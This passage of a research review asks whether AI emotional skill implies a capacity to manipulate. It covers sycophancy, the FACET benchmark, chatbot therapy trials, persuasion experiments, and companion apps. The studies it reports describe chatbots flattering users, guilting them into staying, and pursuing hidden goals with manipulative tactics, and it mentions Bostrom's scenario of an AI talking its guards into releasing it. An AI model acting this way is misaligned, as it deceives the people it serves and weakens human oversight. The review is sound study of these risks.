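OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the related problem of emotional reliance. It says that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of this for users under 18. A model could pass such a test and still take the user's side in every quarrel, so the result is weak evidence about sycophancy.

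All these results come from the companies. A score on Petri's scale also doesn't measure how often a model takes the user's side compared with a person. The models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, so the 51% figure may not hold for newer ones. Anyone with access to the 2,000 Reddit posts could test newer models on them.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A single reply can be both warm and accurate. A model could tell the sad user who thinks the Earth is flat, "I'm sorry things have been so hard lately. The Earth is round, though, and I can explain how we know." Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers reward both qualities, or train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

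Several findings make this look feasible. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, warm replies that told people they had behaved badly worked about as well as neutral ones. In the comparison of ChatGPT with volunteer physicians on Reddit, evaluators rated ChatGPT's replies higher for both information quality and empathy. Claude Opus 4.7 also got better sycophancy scores than two rival models in Anthropic's tests, although this would be stronger evidence if the tests had also shown that users found it just as warm.

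None of this shows that training can preserve both qualities under pressure, and Ibrahim and colleagues call that an open question. They could test it by repeating their experiment with a third set of rewritten replies, equally warm but with many gentle corrections. If models trained on those replies made no more errors than the original models, the extra errors in the warm models would come mostly from careless training examples. If the extra errors persisted, especially with sad users, the link between kindness and agreement would have to come from what the models learned from human writing.

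Personal advice is probably the harder problem. Developers can reward a model for correctly naming the capital of France, but they rarely know whether a user should apologise to his sister, so rewards for correct answers do less to offset rewards for warmth.

### What a high empathy rating can miss

People who rate a reply for empathy have usually just read it and don't see what happens next. Cheng and colleagues' participants were in that position when they gave higher marks to replies that made them less willing to apologise. They rated quality and trust, not empathy, but readers associate validation with empathy, and someone rating a single reply can't easily tell deserved validation from flattery. A reply can therefore be rated higher than another and still serve the person worse.

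This matters less for some of the earlier results. A person who asks what to do about bleach in their eye isn't looking for approval, so agreeing with the person probably contributed little to ChatGPT's lead on such questions. The risk is greater when a patient has already decided to stop taking a medicine, or when a friend describes a break-up and puts all the blame on the other person.

Researchers could deal with much of this by including messages from people who are mistaken or at fault, and having someone who knows the facts judge whether each reply says so. They could then compare empathy ratings for only the replies that do. A chatbot that still led by a wide margin would have shown that it can be kind without misleading people.

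## How models do in longer emotional conversations

Nearly all the results so far come from test questions or ratings of single replies. Comforting someone usually takes longer. A friend has to remember what you said ten minutes ago and try something else when the first suggestion doesn't help. A good test score or a well-liked first reply doesn't show that a model can do this.

### Nine models on FACET

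Lv and colleagues published the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET) in May 2026 to compare what models know about emotions with how they talk to people. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, including 300 questions with an answer key. In the rest, someone describes a problem, such as a cancelled date or a father who needs risky heart surgery, and the model writes a reply.

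The questions cover five skills: recognising an openly expressed emotion, recognising a hidden one, predicting how someone will feel, choosing what to do in a social dilemma, and rating suicide risk on a five-level scale. The first three are harder than the standard emotional intelligence tests because the model has to choose from a list of 62 emotions and gets no credit for a close answer. Some items also have more than one correct emotion.

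The written replies have no answer key, so a judge compares them in pairs and the results go into an Elo rating, *R*, as on EQ-Bench. Under the standard chess formula, the share of contests that model A should win against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

In English, Kimi-k2's rating was 1263 and GPT-5's was 949. A gap of 314 points predicts that Kimi-k2 would win 86% of the time. It actually won almost 99% of their comparisons, leaving out draws. (FACET's version of the system counts a big win for more than a narrow one, so its ratings don't convert exactly into win rates.)

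| Model | All English questions | Hidden emotions | Suicide risk | English dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-k2 | 46.9% | 23.3% | 51.7% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 48.9% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 24.7% | 45.6% | 1150 |
| Grok-4 | 47.1% | 30.6% | 48.3% | 1089 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 49.7% | 30.8% | 56.7% | 1080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 1079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 38.3% | 72.2% | 1041 |
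| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 64.4% | 949 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 24.2% | 41.7% | 891 |

The three models that did best on the questions came sixth, seventh and eighth in dialogue. A rank correlation summarises the whole table. If *d* is the difference between a model's rank on the questions and its rank in dialogue, then for nine models

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(9 × 80) = 1 − (6 × 158)/720 ≈ −0.32

The same calculation for Chinese gives a correlation of −0.30, so the models that knew more about emotions did slightly worse in dialogue, if anything. But with nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a moderate positive link between the two skills is still possible.

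Reply quality and accuracy in judging suicide risk both matter when choosing a model for emotional support. Kimi-k2 wrote the best-rated English replies but put only about half of the suicide risks at the right level. When models misjudged the risk, most tended to overestimate it. Several gave a raised risk rating to someone who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating is the safer mistake, though Lv and colleagues warn that it can push away people who are not in an emergency.

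Lv and colleagues attribute some of the differences to culture. Doubao, from a Chinese company, came first in Chinese dialogue, but models from Chinese developers also took the top three places in English, so familiarity with the language's culture can't be the main reason for a good rating.

### Hidden emotions

No model correctly identified more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions in English, and Lv and colleagues call this skill a universal bottleneck. In one item, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and he tells her not to overthink it. She replies that he and his ex are chatting so happily and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" The correct answer for Mary's hidden emotions is dissatisfaction and anger.

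Mary's line isn't something an English speaker would say. It reads like a translation of something closer to "Should I leave you two alone?", and sarcasm translates poorly. The researchers translated items back to check that the two versions matched, but that doesn't test whether the English sounds natural. The best Chinese score on hidden emotions was 57.6%, so awkward English may account for some of the difficulty.

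The list of emotions also causes problems. In another item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered "grievance", but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. In English, a grievance is roughly a reason for dissatisfaction. The label probably translates the Chinese word *weiqu*, the hurt of being treated unfairly, which is clearly different from aversion. Chinese-speaking models made the same mistake, so translation doesn't fully explain it, but the exact-match rule gives no credit even when the disagreement is over a word.

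Some of the social dilemmas also have debatable answers. In one, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything wrong, and he has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party. According to the answer key, he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many tactful people would do that.

Lv and colleagues report no human scores on the test, so a model that scores 38% on hidden emotions could be far behind the average person or slightly ahead. Testing fifty native speakers of each language would be enough for a rough comparison.

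### Whether the dialogue results show mimicry

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the dialogues and was also one of the nine models tested. The researchers hid the models' names, showed each pair of replies in both orders, and compared Gemini's judgements with those of three psychologists on 75 questions. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies much, since it ranked seventh in English overall, and last at helping people manage their emotions.

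GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly better than Gemini overall, with a kappa of 0.67 against 0.64. Lv and colleagues still chose Gemini as the judge, partly because it agreed better with the psychologists about which replies sounded natural (0.57 against 0.43). They also told it to mark down stock phrases and lists of generic advice, and an English reply of more than 300 words had to be clearly better to count as equal. These rules are defensible for talking to someone in distress, but they partly produce the finding that formulaic replies score badly. The paper says users perceive such replies as inauthentic, but no users rated them.

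GPT-5 placed eighth in English mostly because of its tone. It came last for sounding natural and for matching the user's mood, but second for helping the user manage the emotion. Its rating for that was 1474, behind Kimi-k2's 1602 but well ahead of the other models. Someone terrified of making the wrong decision about their father's surgery might be glad of a brisk reply that lists what to ask the doctor. In Chinese, though, GPT-5 was near the bottom for helping with the emotion too.

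Lv and colleagues suggest that post-training produces "stochastic empathy", meaning statistical imitation of emotional language at the expense of real reasoning about emotion. FACET doesn't test this. The nine models differ in size, data and every stage of training, so the results can't show what post-training did to any of them. A model that understood people perfectly but had learned to answer like a consultant would have GPT-5's profile. Kimi-k2 fits the idea of imitation better, since it wrote the warmest replies but wasn't good at naming emotions. But people can also comfort a friend well without knowing whether to call her feeling dejection, desolation or despair, which are three of the 62 emotions on the list.

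The questions and dialogues also use different stories. A more informative test would have each model reply to a message and then, separately, describe what the person feels and why. If Kimi-k2's replies were just as good when it had misread the situation, it would be fair to call them "mimicry".

FACET also provides little evidence about long conversations. It gives credit for open-ended questions that help a person explore a feeling, but Lv and colleagues acknowledge that most of the scenarios are a single turn, so the model usually doesn't have to respond to the person's answer.

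### Scoring a whole therapy session

Psychologists assess trainee therapists by scoring whole conversations. Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and his colleagues used the same method to assess a chatbot in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. In their study, 65 university students each had one therapy session with the chatbot about problems such as worry, perfectionism or nerves about giving presentations. The sessions used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

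The chatbot therapy sessions described in Dolan (2026), *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, lasted 30 minutes each and averaged 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and guided the chatbot through getting acquainted, working out the problem, trying a technique and saying goodbye. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum of 66 points, with 40 considered adequate.

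| | Result |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's average, adjusted | 38.1 |
| Human therapists' average across 18 earlier studies | 40.3 |
| Chatbot sessions that reached 40 | 30 of 65 |

The human average is barely adequate, so many of the human sessions probably fell short as well. When the researchers used only the six best human studies, the difference from the chatbot was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two were equal, especially with only six studies.

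The chatbot beat the human therapists on general skills, such as showing empathy, validating feelings and working with the client as a partner. It did worse on the specific techniques of CBT, struggling to identify the beliefs behind a problem, help students discover things for themselves and adapt its approach to each student. Suppose a student dreads giving a presentation. A chatbot can have her list the evidence for and against the thought that she'll embarrass herself, which is a standard exercise. But if she really fears that her supervisor will regret taking her on, the exercise won't address that fear, and the chatbot would need to ask a few good questions to discover it. Similarly, the models that drafted replies to patients sounded warm but rarely asked questions.

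The comparison with people is indirect. The human scores came from other studies, with other raters and often with more troubled clients. The raters here also knew they were reading a chatbot's work. They rated text using a scale designed for recordings, and the lack of a voice could raise or lower a chatbot's score for warmth. Herbener also told Dolan that judging chatbots properly may require new scales that account for sycophancy, because therapists are supposed to challenge what their clients believe. A chatbot that validates clients and never disagrees with them might score well on a scale designed for human therapists.

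Studies that directly compared models with human therapists have reached opposite conclusions. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes an Emory University study in which a psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored better than ChatGPT at text-based therapy. But the study tested only one psychiatrist, who may be much better than the average therapist.

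Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes a stronger design. In live, unscripted sessions, 227 people talked to a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's extra software for clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic says the study shows that AI can "reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance". Limbic sells the software, so an independent replication would be useful. If the claim holds up, the technical weaknesses Herbener found may be fairly easy to fix without changing the underlying model.

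Average scores can also hide rare but serious failures, such as a vague answer to someone who mentions suicide. Origo's *Ezt az egy dolgot soha ne kérje a ChatGPT-től!* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a Brown University study in which seven trained counsellors held sessions with chatbots instructed to act as CBT therapists. Three clinical psychologists read the transcripts and identified 15 kinds of ethical risk. The chatbots gave generic advice, sometimes reinforced harmful thoughts, and in some crises failed to direct the person to professional help. This list doesn't show how often chatbots fail in these ways, or how often human therapists do.

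### Social goals and memory

In much of social life, people's goals conflict more than they do in therapy. SOTOPIA, a simulation that Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests how models handle such situations. Two characters meet, each with a private goal, such as getting a good price from the other without spoiling the friendship. Judges score whether each character reached their goal, kept their secrets, followed social rules and stayed on good terms with the other. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 was significantly worse than people at achieving its goals.

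Later models have done better than GPT-4, but some of the improvement may not be real. In SOTOPIA-π, a 2024 follow-up, researchers trained a small model on social interactions until GPT-4 rated it about as highly as GPT-4 itself. Human judges rated it lower, and the researchers concluded that model judges overestimate models trained specifically for social interaction. The same could happen on any benchmark that uses a model as the judge, including FACET and EQ-Bench.

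*Lifelong-SOTOPIA*, which Hitesh Goel and Hao Zhu published in 2025, is closer to a real relationship because the characters meet repeatedly. Every model they tested became less believable and less successful as the episodes went on. A better memory system helped, but in scenarios that depended on earlier events, even the best models reached their goals significantly less often than people did. These results may no longer hold for the models of late 2026, which can handle much longer texts. They still show why a good first reply is a poor guide to the twentieth conversation, when a friend would remember what you had said before.

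### Voice

Speech carries emotional information that text leaves out, but there is much less evidence on it. FACET and the therapy transcripts are text-only. The best experiment on voice tested how a model's voice affects users, not how well a model recognizes a person's tone. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or by talking to a neutral or a more expressive voice.

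At first, people who talked to the chatbot by voice seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. These advantages shrank among the heaviest users, especially with the neutral voice. In every version, heavier users were lonelier, though lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human, so it doesn't show whether a phone call with a stranger would have helped more.

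### Whether people get better

If chatbots are good at emotional conversation, people who talk to them about their problems should end up feeling better. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 randomised trials that tested this by measuring depression or anxiety. The average benefit over the control groups was 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

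The table shows the results for depression. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot user had milder symptoms than a randomly chosen member of the control group, using the same formula as the comparison of chatbots with doctors. If the chatbot had no benefit, this chance would be 50%.

| Participants | Benefit (SMD) | 95% confidence interval | Chance of milder symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
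| Clinical | 0.64 | 0.20 to 1.09 | 67% |
| Subclinical | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.55 | 59% |
| Nonclinical | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 52% |
| All 38 trials | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.46 | 59% |

The trials listed by Sohn and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that chatbots help most when people are more severely depressed. They count a trial as clinical if its participants had some medical or psychiatric condition, and only two of the ten clinical trials recruited people for depression, in both cases alongside other problems. The others include people with diabetes, insomnia, chronic pain, panic disorder and irritable bowel syndrome. One of the ten tested a chatbot that helped people with Parkinson's disease practise smiling and speaking.

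The evidence is also poor. The researchers judged 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mostly because people knew whether they had a chatbot and rated their own symptoms. The depression results showed signs of publication bias, so small trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The true average could easily be smaller than 0.31.

Even a solid result would be weak evidence about empathy, because most of these chatbots were not language models writing their own replies. In 31 of the trials, the chatbot was retrieval-based, meaning it picked its replies from an existing stock. Any benefit from such a chatbot can't come from a model's skill at understanding someone and finding the right words, though the chatbot can still sound kind if a person wrote kind messages for it. Only eight trials used chatbots that generate text, and their pooled benefit was not statistically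 significant, possibly because there were so few trials. The review found no significant difference between the two types.

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot is Heinz and colleagues' trial of Therabot, which recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Cheng (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that people who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. This result is encouraging for Therabot as a whole, but it doesn't show how much warm replies contributed. Users also got therapeutic techniques, a reason to think about their problems regularly and the hope that comes with starting treatment, while the people on the waiting list got none of this.

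Comparing a chatbot with written self-help comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2024) compared Limbic's chatbot app with digital workbooks that also taught CBT. The app guides people through exercises and has a "Let's Chat" feature for emotional support, according to the published version, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. People engaged with the app 2.4 times as much as with the workbooks on the company's main measure. But the company claims only that the app was "as safe and effective" as the workbooks after six weeks.

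A friendly conversation may keep people coming back without making them any less depressed, at least over six weeks. Keeping them engaged could still matter in the long run, since most people abandon self-help books and a treatment can't help someone who has stopped using it. To find out what empathy itself adds, a trial would have to give two groups the same chatbot and exercises, but make the chatbot warm for one group and politely neutral for the other. If symptoms fell equally in both groups, the warmth would not have helped reduce them.

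The trials provide even less evidence about harm. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. Heinz and colleagues did have staff monitor conversations, a safeguard that people using ordinary chatbots don't have. The staff intervened 15 times because of concerns for a participant's safety, such as talk of suicide, and another 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice.

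## Whether emotional skill amounts to a capacity to manipulate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an AI much smarter than people might have. An AI with this power could recruit human helpers, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade a government to adopt its plans. Manipulation takes more than understanding feelings, and emotional intelligence tests and empathy ratings cover little of what else it requires. High scores can still look like an early sign of this power, because anyone who understands feelings well should also know how to exploit them.

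### What manipulation takes

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person rather than by giving them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes much the same distinction between rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, and manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny.

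Suppose a company tells its companion chatbot to get a widower to renew his subscription. The chatbot has to work out that he dreads the evenings, predict that the thought of losing his nightly chats will move him more than a discount, and put that thought into words. If he hesitates, it has to try something else. It also needs the aim of getting him to renew, which here comes from the company.

| Step | Emotional intelligence tests | Ratings of empathy |
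|---|---|---|
| Reading the person | In part, from a full written description | Only indirectly |
| Predicting what will move them | In part, but only towards a helpful result | No |
| Finding the words | No, because the test lists the options | Yes, for words of comfort |
| Adjusting to their response | No | Rarely, because most raters see one reply |
| Having the aim | No | No |

The tests give credit for answers that help the person in the story. In the STEM question about Surbhi, whose new colleagues are unfriendly, the best answer is to make an effort to talk to people. No option is to tell Surbhi that his colleagues will never like him and that he should confide in you instead, so the test can't show whether a model knows how well such manipulation might work.

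The same knowledge could still be used to help or to manipulate. Someone who knows that company eases loneliness already knows most of what they need to exploit a lonely person. Psychologists could check this by keeping the stories and changing the answer key, so that the right answer is the remark that would make Surbhi most dependent on the speaker. A model that scored well under both keys would have knowledge that works for either purpose.

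Emotional intelligence tests don't measure whether a model aims to manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes several ways a language model could end up manipulating people without being asked to. It could imitate the manipulation in novels and other training text, or manipulate people because that helps with some other goal. Training on human approval could also reward a model for fooling the people who judge its answers, for example by sounding authoritative when it is wrong. In most persuasion experiments, though, the researchers give the model its aim by telling it what to argue for.

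### Skill and motive in people

People who are inclined to manipulate others aren't especially good with emotions, on average, which suggests that emotional skill isn't enough to make someone a manipulator. *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) found that people high in Machiavellianism, the tendency to use others for one's own ends, had lower emotional intelligence on both a questionnaire and a performance test. They did score higher on the researchers' new scale of emotional manipulation.

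That average doesn't show what happens when the inclination and the skill occur in the same person. Stéphane Côté and colleagues studied this in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011). They tested people's knowledge of how to regulate emotions, which is close to what the STEM measures. In the first study, people who cared more about being moral behaved more generously in a social dilemma, a game in which the selfish choice hurts the group. In the second study, people who were more Machiavellian behaved worse towards their colleagues. Both links were stronger among people who knew more about regulating emotions.

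In the second study, the pattern has this form:

harm = *a* + *b* × Machiavellianism + *c* × knowledge + *d* × (Machiavellianism × knowledge)

Each extra point of Machiavellianism added more to the harm a person did if that person had more emotional knowledge. Emotional knowledge also strengthened the effect of kind motives.

However, not all the harm in that study was manipulation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* gives the example of humiliating coworkers, which doesn't take much subtlety. Nagler and colleagues (2014) studied emotional manipulation itself in 594 people and found that its link with emotional intelligence depended on how narcissistic or psychopathic the participants were. But the study used self-reported emotional intelligence, which is a poor guide to ability.

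Austin, Saklofske and colleagues (2014), in *Associations of the managing the emotions of others (MEOS) scale with personality*, point out that most research on managing other people's emotions has studied attempts to help. Their questionnaire also covers self-serving tactics, such as flattery, sulking and making someone feel guilty. Nobody seems to have built an ability test of these tactics for people or models.

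If the human results carry over to language models, a model's high score for emotional skill is a warning only if the model also has a harmful goal. But a model can acquire a harmful goal much more easily than a person can. Most people with good emotional skills have reasons not to manipulate others, such as affection, conscience or the fear of getting caught. For a model, one line of instructions from its operator may be enough to give it such a goal, and the same model could comfort a patient and later pressure a customer.

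### Facts compared with emotional appeals

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for it. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

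The researchers also gave the models one of eight randomly chosen instructions on how to argue. Two of these depend on understanding the other person. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out someone's views and listens before arguing. In moral reframing, the persuader ties the argument to values the person already holds. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, which moved people by 8.3 points. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points.

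Telling the models about the person didn't help much either, adding an average of 0.4 points of persuasion across all the methods. In some conversations the models had the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some of the later methods added details such as age, education and party. The number of checkable claims mattered far more. Across the eight instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points.

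So emotional and personal appeals seem to have contributed little, at least on political issues. But the results don't rule out a role for emotional skill. Every model could read what the person wrote during the conversation, so the extra details may have added little that it couldn't infer. The conversations also lasted only nine minutes on average, and listening takes time that a model could use for arguments.

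The number of claims doesn't explain everything, either. In one experiment, the researchers had two open models draft at least 12 versions of each reply. Another model, trained on earlier conversations, then picked the version most likely to change the person's mind. This made the models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for

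1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

or about 15% of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, because the value of a claim may differ between models. The rest could have come from better arguments, clearer writing or a more sympathetic tone. The researchers didn't test the models' emotional skill, so the data can't show which.

When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Misleading someone with false claims can be manipulation, and it takes no insight into their feelings. But the falsehoods didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

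### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people, which the 2025 experiments hadn't done. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after spending eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

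The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
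| AI without limits | about 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the unlimited AI. But its advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

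An AI with superhuman insight into people should have kept some of its advantage when its arguments were the same length as the humans'. This one lost its advantage, although matching some of the world's best debaters is still impressive. But the comparison isn't a fair test of emotional skill, because the researchers had told the models to argue with facts and didn't include an AI that relied on reading people's feelings.

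The human persuaders could choose their own approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, though the persuaders may have described their methods inaccurately.

People also rated their conversation partners. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies lowered its ratings by about 12 points out of 100 for strength of argument and by about 7 for making people feel understood. The models' emotional skill hadn't changed, so part of the feeling of being understood must have come from longer or faster replies. This fits the evidence that length raises empathy ratings.

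The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to Claude gave 21p more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

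People who talked to Claude rated it as more empathetic and better at stirring their emotions than people who talked to human canvassers rated the canvassers. But they also rated Claude higher on all 14 questions about its methods, with the biggest differences for making a plan to give and building up from small commitments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. They had told Claude to explain what donations achieve, so it is unclear how much, if at all, its apparent empathy contributed to the donations. They measured how emotionally skilled Claude seemed to people it had just tried to persuade, rather than testing its skill directly.

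Someone who gives to a children's charity after learning what the money does hasn't been manipulated. It is more worrying that people could hardly tell when a persuader was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. This fading is reassuring about elections, where the effect of a conversation in spring has to last until autumn, but less so about Bostrom's example of the guard or ordinary fraud, where the persuader needs only one decision.

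### Goodbyes on companion apps

Most companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, earn more when people stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells on each of six such apps. GPT-4o played the user, sending a standard goodbye after four exchanges, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

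Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies. The audit can't show where the behaviour came from. Companies may have designed it to keep users, but the models may also have learned it from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay.

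The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed lines, and they could then leave or keep chatting.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |
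| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

The abstract's claim that these lines raised engagement "by up to 14×" sounds enormous because hardly anyone kept writing after a friendly goodbye. The most effective line kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds. It was the least emotional of the five and worked by making people curious. The other lines made some people angry enough to write back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any of the lines.

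Jessie used the same words on everyone, without reading anyone's mood or working out what would move them. A second experiment found that the curiosity line worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after 15 minutes, so it didn't need much of a bond. In a third, people who read about a clingy or coercive chatbot were more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the curiosity line had no such effect. Crude manipulation can therefore work with almost no emotional skill, at least when the goal is only another minute of conversation.

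De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure Jessie's emotional skill, but their method could show how much such skill adds to manipulation. Researchers could give half the users a fixed line and the other half a line the model wrote for them after reading the whole conversation. If the personal lines kept people in the conversation much longer, the model's understanding of those users would have made it better at manipulating them.

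Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute is also very different from making them depend on a chatbot. The best experiment on dependence is the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Besides varying the voice, they assigned people to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The personal conversations tended to produce less dependence than the open-ended ones, when they should have produced the most if emotional closeness were the main cause. They did, however, leave people slightly lonelier.

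Heavier users were more dependent in every group, but as with loneliness, the heavy use may have been a result of dependence rather than its cause. The researchers hadn't told ChatGPT to make anyone dependent, so the trial shows how reliance can develop without any attempt at manipulation. They didn't measure ChatGPT's emotional skill, so the trial can't show whether a more perceptive model would make reliance worse.

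### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

Several AI companies now discuss manipulation in the documents they publish with new models. Google reported results from manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind later described the tests in full. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person made a choice about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and some choices meant giving up part of a bonus payment.

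A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one of the options. In half of the conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, false promises or false urgency. In the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive the person or make things up.

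In the policy conversations, another language model found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Even without that instruction, the researchers had given Gemini a covert goal, which ordinary users don't do.

More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On policy, people who talked to Gemini changed their views more often than those who read the cards, but instructing Gemini to manipulate made no significant difference. The instruction did increase its influence on one measure in the investment task and one in the supplement task. In the supplement task, Gemini without the instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preference.

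The kind of tactic may matter more than the number. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. Guilt also didn't keep anyone talking to Jessie. But Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt mostly when people were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct for the number they tested.

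The comparison with cards makes it hard to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion, because a conversation can explain an investment better than a card, and people may change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". A better comparison group would have talked to a version of Gemini that made an honest case with no hidden goal.

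The researchers counted emotional tactics but didn't measure how well Gemini understood the people it was talking to. A model that used guilt badly in every reply would have a higher count than one that used it once at the right moment. The researchers also list mental health, companionship and romance as areas for later study, and emotional skill would probably matter most there.

### Arguments for and against the inference

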